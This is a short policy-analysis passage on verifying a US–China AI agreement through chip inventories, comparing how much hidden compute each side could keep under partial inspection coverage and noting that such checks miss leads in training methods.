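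Checks can be useful without catching every violation. Each government mainly fears that the other has a large secret lead, and a reliable inventory of chips would limit how many a hidden project could have. An agreement that let both states keep large programmes would also be easier to verify than a complete ban, because a small hidden project matters less when the other side has a large open one.

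An agreement that required inspectors to account for the same percentage of chips in both countries would reassure Washington far more than Beijing. If inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents, at most 90,000 would remain unexplained. Five American companies own at least 14 million, and 5 per cent of that is 700,000, well over a third of China's total. To leave no more than 100,000 unexplained on either side, inspectors would have to account for about 94 per cent of China's chips but more than 99 per cent of those companies' chips.

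These checks are also much better at limiting a lead in chips than a lead in methods. If a secret method let a state build a dangerous model with a few thousand chips, even 99 per cent coverage could miss the project. Partial checks are therefore most useful while frontier training still needs tens of thousands of chips, and they will become less reassuring the longer the two governments wait, because compute requirements are falling.
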